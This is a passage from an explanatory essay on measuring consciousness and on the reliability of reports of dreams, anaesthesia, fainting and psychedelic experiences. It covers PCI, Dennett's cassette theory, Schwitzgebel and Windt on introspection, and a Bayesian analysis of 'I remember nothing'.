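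Some results fit poorly with integrated information theory. In *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, propofol and sevoflurane made rats' EEGs less varied, as expected, but raised certain estimates of integrated information. A defender could discount this result because the estimates are only rough substitutes for the quantity in the theory, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain. But PCI is also a substitute, so the same reasoning weakens the support it gives the theory.

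The results support the distinction between consciousness and responsiveness more strongly than they support either theory. To decide between the theories, researchers would need to compare unresponsive people who were dreaming with others on the same drug who were not dreaming, and see whether the difference lay at the front or the back of the cortex.

### Validating a measure against reports

Casali and colleagues describe waking, sleep and anaesthesia as conditions in which the level of consciousness "was known". For sleep and anaesthesia, the evidence for that level is mainly that people did not respond and later had nothing to report. Casarotto and colleagues used people's reports directly to set the PCI threshold. But PCI is meant to detect consciousness in people who cannot report it.

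If some of the volunteers on propofol had brief dreams and forgot them, the researchers would have put them in the unconscious group. The threshold could still separate the two groups perfectly, but it would be separating people who remember an experience from people who do not. A vegetative patient with a low score might then be conscious but unable to form memories, and the test would miss them.

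Scientific American's *A New Method to Measure Consciousness Discovered* describes the underlying difficulty that an outside observer has no access to another person's experience. Integrated information theory adds to this difficulty. In a passage that Gamez quotes in *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness*, Tononi says a mechanism that integrates information is conscious "independent of its ability to report". If he is right, there could be conscious states that no report could confirm.

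Newer measures can have the same problem. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* describes a deep-learning index that agreed closely with PCI under anaesthesia (a correlation of 0.89). This shows that the two measures detect similar states, but if PCI misclassifies forgotten dreams, the new index probably does too.

Ugail and Howard's index combines three features of brain activity, which they weighted to best separate states already labelled as high or reduced in consciousness. They also tested it on simulated brain activity, where the psychedelic state scored 0.92 and ordinary waking 0.66. But they had built the simulations to differ in the features the index measures, so the ranking shows that the index works as designed, not that people on psychedelics are more conscious.

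A measure of consciousness can be useful even if researchers first rely on people's reports to develop it. Early thermometers had to roughly match what people felt as hot and cold. Once different kinds of thermometer agreed with each other, people could trust them over their own skin and explain why the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. A measure of consciousness might similarly come to correct some of the reports that researchers used to develop it.

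Research on PCI has made some progress towards this. Minimally conscious patients, whom doctors identify by their behaviour rather than their memories, get high PCI scores. So did two patients with locked-in syndrome (0.51 to 0.62), who were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes. But all these patients showed some sign of awareness, so we can't tell from their scores how well the test works in people who show none. Chauhan and Khan say that complexity measures for use in operating theatres still need trials that follow patients forward in time.

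A better test could be to give volunteers enough midazolam to prevent lasting memories but not enough to stop them from answering questions, and measure PCI while they talked. If the scores stayed above 0.31 in people who later remembered nothing, PCI would be detecting more than the ability to remember. Casali and colleagues came close to this with six lightly sedated volunteers, who still responded and scored between 0.34 and 0.42. But they compared the scores with how easily the volunteers could be roused, not with what the volunteers later remembered.

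## How far can reports of losing and regaining consciousness be trusted?

Researchers set the threshold for the perturbational complexity index using what volunteers said when they woke, and most of the evidence about dreams in faints and under anaesthesia also comes from people's own accounts. An honest account can still be wrong, because several steps between having an experience and describing it can fail.

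### Where a report can fail

| Step | What can go wrong | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the memory | The brain keeps no lasting trace | Patients squeeze a hand on command under anaesthesia and later remember nothing |
| Dating it | The person remembers a scene but not when it occurred | A dreamlet that includes the body's jerks may come from the middle of a faint or the end |
| Retrieving it | A trace exists but does not come to mind | Some surgical patients realise only days or weeks later that they were aware |
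| Putting it into words | The person and the questioner use a word differently | Sedated volunteers said they had not dreamed, then described lying in the scanner |
| Willingness to tell | The person hides the experience, or tries to please the questioner | Some pilots kept quiet about losing consciousness |

A better question may help someone recall or describe an experience, but only if the brain stored a memory of it.

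People can also sincerely describe something that did not happen, as the pilots who confabulated did.

What people report also depends on how a researcher asks. In a dream study by Merritt and colleagues, people reported ten times as many emotions when they went through their dreams line by line as when they described them freely. The extra questions may have led people to mention emotions they had left out, or to add ones they hadn't felt in the dream.

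### Could a dream exist only as a memory?

Most people assume that dreams are experiences they have during sleep and remember on waking. Dennett (1976), in *Are Dreams Experiences?*, considers how this could turn out to be false. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had already argued that the meaning of "sound asleep" rules out having experiences. Dennett thought a definition could not settle the matter and treated it as a question for science.

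On the ordinary view of dreaming, he says, the brain composes a story, presents it to the dreamer as an experience, and records it in memory. He describes dreams that seem to anticipate the event that ends them. In one of his own, he searched at length for a neighbour's goat. When he found her she bleated, and the bleat turned into the buzz of his alarm clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* gives an older example from Alfred Maury, who dreamed a long story about the French Revolution that ended with his execution by guillotine. He woke to find the headboard had fallen on his neck.

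If the goat story was leading up to a bleat before the alarm sounded, the dreaming brain would have had to foresee the alarm. Coincidence may explain such cases, but Dennett also suggests two other possibilities. The brain might run through the whole dream very quickly between the noise and full waking. Or it might store ready-made dreams with different endings, and the noise might cause it to insert a suitable one into memory, like a cassette into a player. The dreamer would then remember a dream they had never experienced.

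Dennett extends this *cassette theory* to all dreams. On this theory, the brain composes a story during sleep and stores it without the sleeper experiencing anything. The person then wakes with a memory of the story's events.

A person's conviction that they had an experience cannot refute the cassette theory. If I seem to be in pain now, I am having an experience now, but my memory of an earlier pain may be false. Dennett claims only that dreamers have no special authority to reject the theory, not that it is true.

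To show what other evidence might count, Dennett imagines a woman called Jones. Something happens in her brain at noon, and at 12:15 she vividly remembers having seen a ghost at noon, although she had calmly carried on with what she was doing. He thinks we would say she had a false memory at 12:15 rather than a hallucination at noon, because nothing at noon affected her behaviour. By this test, a nightmare that makes the sleeper moan and sweat is an experience, but a quiet dream might not be unless it involved much of the brain's normal system for controlling behaviour.

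A patient who squeezes a hand on command and then forgets doing so passes Dennett's test, because the command affected what the patient did. It is less clear that someone who lies limp during a faint and later describes a beach passes. But lying still is weak evidence that the person experienced nothing, because their brain had temporarily lost control of their muscles.

Most philosophers now think that dreams during sleep are experiences. They rely mainly on three findings:

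- **REM sleep.** People report dreams after about 82% of awakenings from REM sleep, compared with 43% from other stages. During REM sleep, brain areas involved in vision, movement and emotion are very active while the body is almost paralysed, which would explain why most dreamers lie still.
- **Lucid dreams.** Some people know that they are dreaming and can move their eyes in a pattern they agreed with researchers beforehand. A few have responded to sounds while still asleep. When dreamers signal the start and end of an action, it takes about as long as it would in waking life, or slightly longer.
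- **Acting out dreams.** People with REM sleep behaviour disorder lack the usual paralysis. They may run or fight in their sleep, and often describe a matching dream on waking.

Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, points out that a determined sceptic could accept all of this, attributing the brain activity to unconscious composition and treating lucid and acted-out dreams as exceptions. But it would be odd if dreaming felt like something only to sleepers who could show it. Someone who responds to a sound during a dream also comes close to meeting Dennett's test.

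These replies are less helpful for faints, because the volunteers and pilots who fainted did not send agreed signals during their dreamlets. They were also unresponsive for only seconds and came round confused, whereas a period of REM sleep can last many minutes. The idea that people assemble the memory on waking is therefore more plausible for a dreamlet than for an ordinary dream.

### Can people describe even a present experience?

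Faulty memory may not be the only reason these reports are unreliable. Schwitzgebel (2008) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make large mistakes about their current experiences, even when they are calm and paying attention.

For example, many people think they see a wide area sharply at once, such as a square foot of their desk. But the eye picks out fine detail only in a central area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. A person who stares straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card in from the side usually has to bring it almost to the centre before they can name it. As Schwitzgebel acknowledges, this tests what people can see rather than what their experience is like. But when he asks people to attend to the areas they are not looking at directly, most decide that their experience was never as sharp as they had thought.

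He also describes a 2002 seminar where philosophers spent a week discussing questions including whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond images and emotions. At the end, 17 said it does and eight disagreed. Unless their minds differed greatly, some of them were wrong about an experience they had been having all week.

Schwitzgebel accepts that people can hardly be mistaken about a vivid pain or a bright colour directly in front of them. His argument therefore does little to undermine a report of severe pain or a white light, but it is a bigger problem for reports that there was no self or that time did not exist. These describe the basic structure of an experience, which people find hard to judge even when sober. Many items in psychedelic questionnaires are of this kind.

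Windt defends reports of dreams, partly by answering another of Schwitzgebel's arguments. From about 1930 to 1960, most people said they dreamed mainly in black and white, but in the 1960s most came to say they dreamed in colour. Schwitzgebel suspects that films and television changed people's opinions about their dreams more than the dreams themselves. But Windt notes that Schwitzgebel relies on descriptions of individual dreams from the 1940s, which mention colour about as often as later ones do. He therefore trusts reports of particular dreams to discredit general opinions about dreaming. Windt argues that any sceptic who appeals to conflicting reports has to trust some of them.

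Windt's own argument is an inference to the best explanation. People wake up and describe vivid scenes, as we would expect if they had been experiencing those scenes. The cassette theory requires a special way of putting memories into the brain that isn't needed in waking life. It also makes it hard to explain why some people stop dreaming although their memory is otherwise good, and why people with amnesia can describe images they saw while falling asleep. Windt concludes that researchers should trust dream reports by default if they collect them under good conditions, especially soon after waking the sleeper.

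Windt and Schwitzgebel agree on a good deal. Schwitzgebel thinks science cannot do without introspection, and Windt recommends moderate distrust of reports. Her case is convincing for ordinary dreams but does not fully apply to anaesthesia, because a surgical patient wakes with drugs still in the brain, whereas a sleeper can be alert within moments of waking.

Windt also trusts people who say they did not dream, and she regards claims about experiences that nobody could report as unscientific. That goes too far for anaesthesia, where a patient squeezing a hand on command can be evidence of an experience they will never be able to report.

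### What is "I remember nothing" worth?

Dennett uses the example of John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who was famous for his detailed memory of White House meetings. If Dean said he could not recall a colleague being at a meeting, the colleague was probably absent, because Dean would have remembered him. The same answer from a forgetful person would be much weaker evidence.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. It gives the probability that someone had an experience, given that they remember nothing:

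P(experience | no memory) = P(experience) × P(no memory | experience) ÷ P(no memory)

Suppose that half of 1,000 anaesthetised patients had an experience. This 50%, chosen arbitrarily to keep the example simple, is the prior probability, the estimate before anyone asks them. Suppose also that 6% of those who had an experience remember it, which is about the highest rate compatible with the recent studies of hand squeezing. Finally, suppose that 1% of the patients who experienced nothing report an experience anyway, perhaps because they dreamed in the recovery room and thought the dream had happened under anaesthesia.

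| | Remember something | Remember nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 500 who had an experience | 30 | 470 |
| 500 who had none | 5 | 495 |

In total, 965 patients say they remember nothing, and 470 of them had an experience. This answer therefore lowers the probability that a patient had an experience only from 50% to 48.7%. It would lower a prior probability of 10% to about 9.5%, and one of 90% to about 89.5%.

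By contrast, 30 of the 35 patients who report an experience had one, so a positive report raises the probability that a patient had an experience from 50% to 86%. The next table repeats the calculation for higher recall rates, keeping the 50% prior and the 1% rate of false reports.

| Share of experiences that people remember | Probability of an experience after "I remember nothing" | Probability after "I remember something" |
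|---|---|---|
| 6% | 49% | 86% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 82% | 15% | 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 99% |

The 82% row uses the share of awakenings from REM sleep that produce dream reports. That share would equal the recall rate if people always dreamed in REM sleep. "I remember nothing" is therefore useful evidence from a healthy sleeper whom a researcher has just woken, but almost worthless from a patient who has received midazolam, which blocks new memories.

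A positive report is strong evidence of an experience only if false reports are rare. If 6% of the patients without an experience also reported one, there would be 30 true reports and 30 false ones, so a patient who reported an experience would have only a 50% chance of having had one. Nobody knows how common false reports are after fainting or anaesthesia.

Even a true report is weak evidence of when the experience occurred. Suppose someone who fainted reports dreaming of a beach, and the dream is equally likely to have come from the deepest part of the faint or from its last few seconds. The person would describe the dream the same way in either case, so the description doesn't make either time more likely.

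A detail from a known moment could change the odds of when a dream occurred. Suppose researchers play the sound of a barking dog only during the deepest part, and the person reports dreaming about a barking dog. If one in ten dreams from that part would include a barking dog, compared with one in 100 from the last few seconds before waking, even odds would become ten to one in favour of the earlier time. This assumes that the brain rarely stores a sound and uses it in a later dream.

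The same reasoning applies to what an experience seems to reveal. If a drug would convince people that everything is one whether or not this is true, their conviction is no evidence for it. A patient who repeats an unusual remark by the surgeon gives much better evidence of having perceived something real, because they would be unlikely to guess the remark.

### Special problems with psychedelics

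People who take a psychedelic in an experiment usually know what it is supposed to do. In *Tripping on Nothing* (2020), Olson and colleagues gave 33 students a placebo and told them it was a drug resembling psilocybin. The room had music, paintings and coloured lights, and actors in the group pretended to feel effects. Many students noticed nothing, but 61% reported some effect. Some said the paintings moved, and a few gave ratings typical of a moderate or high dose of psilocybin.

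Comparing a psychedelic with a placebo does not remove the effect of expectation, because people can nearly always tell which they received.

Expectation cannot explain most of the psychedelic experience. People who took LSD with the blocker ketanserin could reasonably expect a strong effect, but they did not have the experience. Expectation probably has more influence on how people interpret an experience, such as whether they call it sacred.

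Questionnaires can add to this influence. A person who felt unusually calm and connected to their friends may not think to say they were at one with the universe until a questionnaire offers those words. The Ego-Dissolution Inventory also gives people no clear way to answer "I don't remember". Dream research suggests this matters. Schredl and colleagues found that fewer people reported black-and-white dreams when they could say they had forgotten the colours. Psychedelic researchers could similarly separate "I had no sense of self" from "I don't remember whether I had one".

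Psychedelics can also produce a feeling of insight without any insight, as nitrous oxide did for William James. Ordinary puzzles can have a milder effect. In *Irrelevant Insights Make Worldviews Ring True* (2022), Laukkonen and colleagues showed people statements about human nature or the world, each with one word scrambled. People rated a statement as truer if they had an "aha" feeling when they unscrambled the word, although solving an anagram is no evidence for the statement. A psychedelic might attach a much stronger feeling of this kind to whatever the person is thinking about.

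Psychedelics may distort memory in a related way. Doss and colleagues (2023) reanalysed experiments on many kinds of drug and found that psychedelics tend to impair recollection of specific details but spare, or even strengthen, the sense that something is familiar. A new idea might then feel like a truth the person has always known. People may also remember the general meaning of a trip better than its events, which would leave them more details to fill in later.

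The beliefs people form after a trip can affect how they describe it. For *Psychedelics Alter Metaphysical Beliefs* (2021), Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people before and after they used psychedelics. On average, people moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. This change was still present six months later. More suggestible people tended to change more.

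The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend psychedelic ceremonies may already be open to such beliefs. But Timmermann and colleagues found similar changes in a clinical trial, so self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A belief someone acquires on a drug may be true, but the person needs some other reason to think so. Someone who has come to believe that the universe is conscious may also remember a vague sense of presence as an encounter with it.

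### Which methods make reports more reliable?

#### Immediate questioning

Asking people about an experience immediately gives them less time to forget or reshape it. Surgical patients report more dreams when researchers question them as soon as they wake, and dream researchers generally regard reports from timed awakenings as the best available.

But questioning people sooner, or encouraging them to expect dreams, could also increase false reports, so a higher rate of dream reports does not by itself make each report more trustworthy. For example, a new method might raise the share of experiences that people reported from 6% to 60%, but also raise the share of people without an experience who falsely reported one from 1% to 10%. If the probability of an experience was 50% before the person answered, a positive report would raise it to 86% with either method. "I remember nothing" would be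 more informative with the new method, lowering the probability to 31% instead of 49%.

#### Repeated interviews

Interviewing people again can show which parts of an account change. Greyson (2007) gave 72 people the same questionnaire about their near-death experiences roughly two decades apart, and their scores did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that people increasingly exaggerate them over time. But a total score can stay the same while the details change. The accounts may also have changed and then settled before the first questionnaire, since those of Martial's hospital patients changed within months.

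A memory can also remain vivid while becoming less accurate. Talarico and Rubin (2003) asked 54 students how they had heard about the September 11 attacks, and about an ordinary event, the day after the attacks and again up to 32 weeks later. The students' accounts of the two events became less consistent at about the same rate, but they stayed much more confident in their memory of hearing the news.

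So the vividness of near-death memories does not show that they are accurate. Palmieri, Calvo and colleagues (2014), in *“Reality” of near-death-experience memories*, compared ten people who had had near-death experiences with ten who had not. The first group recalled the near-death experience and a very happy real event, while the second recalled a happy real event and an imagined one, such as a dream or a fantasy. Near-death memories were about as detailed and emotional as memories of real events and differed from memories of imagined ones.

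Palmieri and colleagues conclude that people store near-death experiences as memories of something they actually experienced. They may be right, but under the cassette theory an inserted memory would also feel like a real one. The near-death and imagined memories also came from different people, and those with near-death experiences belonged to an association devoted to the subject, so they may have told their stories many times. The hypnosis used to help people remember added detail to real, near-death and imagined memories alike, so the extra detail is not evidence that a memory is true.

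#### Micro-phenomenological interviews

The moment-by-moment interviews with people who had inhaled 5-MeO-DMT are called micro-phenomenological interviews. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) tested the method with a trick from an earlier experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly gave them a photograph of the other one. In the earlier experiment, people missed the swap about 80% of the time and explained a choice they had not made. People noticed the swap 80% of the time when Petitmengin's team guided them through a close description of their choice.

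This is good evidence that careful interviewing can improve reports, although the extra time and attention may have helped as much as the technique. However, the people were alert and had made the choice moments earlier. The method cannot supply a memory the brain failed to store, so it was of little help to the people on 5-MeO-DMT who had memory gaps. Long interviews after a drug experience also give people more time to invent details, and researchers cannot check for this by secretly swapping the experience, as they can with a choice.

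#### Trained observers

Training might help people notice and describe more. Around 1900, the psychologist E. B. Titchener trained observers to describe their experiences in detail. But his laboratory and a rival one in Würzburg, which also used practised observers, disagreed about whether people can think without images. Schwitzgebel sees no robust scientific evidence that training prevents most mistakes.

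Training can also teach people what to expect. An experienced meditator may be better than a beginner at noticing a faint sense of self, but may also have learned from a teacher that the self is an illusion. Windt adds a problem specific to dreams, which is that people cannot deliberately observe what is happening in an ordinary dream, so training may improve the report but not the observation. Lucid dreamers can observe their dreams, but those are no longer ordinary dreams.

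#### Signals during the episode

Someone who signals during the episode needs only enough memory to understand the question and answer it. Patients under anaesthesia have responded by squeezing a hand when interviews after surgery missed these responses completely, and lucid dreamers have used eye movements to signal that they were dreaming at a known time. Such signals are the best available method for telling whether someone is conscious at a particular moment.

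It also has limits. A squeeze carries very little information, and a patient who is dreaming and cannot hear the question will not answer it. Asking can also change the experience by drawing the patient's attention back to the room.

#### Physiological time markers

Brain recordings and bodily movements can help show when an experience happened if the person cannot signal at the time. Horikawa and colleagues (2013) repeatedly woke three people as they fell asleep in a scanner and asked what they had seen. The researchers had trained a computer program on brain activity recorded while the same three people looked at pictures. From activity in the seconds before waking, the program predicted which of two kinds of object a person would report. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

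This suggests that the images were already present in the brain before the researchers woke the person, rather than made up afterwards. Someone who accepted the cassette theory could still say that the brain was composing the images unconsciously. The program also depended on reports, since it could only learn what to look for from what people said they had seen.

Doing the same for faints would be difficult, because people move as they fall, and they recover within seconds. It might be easier under steady sedation, where researchers could wake the same person many times. If brain activity well before waking matched the dream the person then described, this would count against the idea that the dream arose only as they woke.
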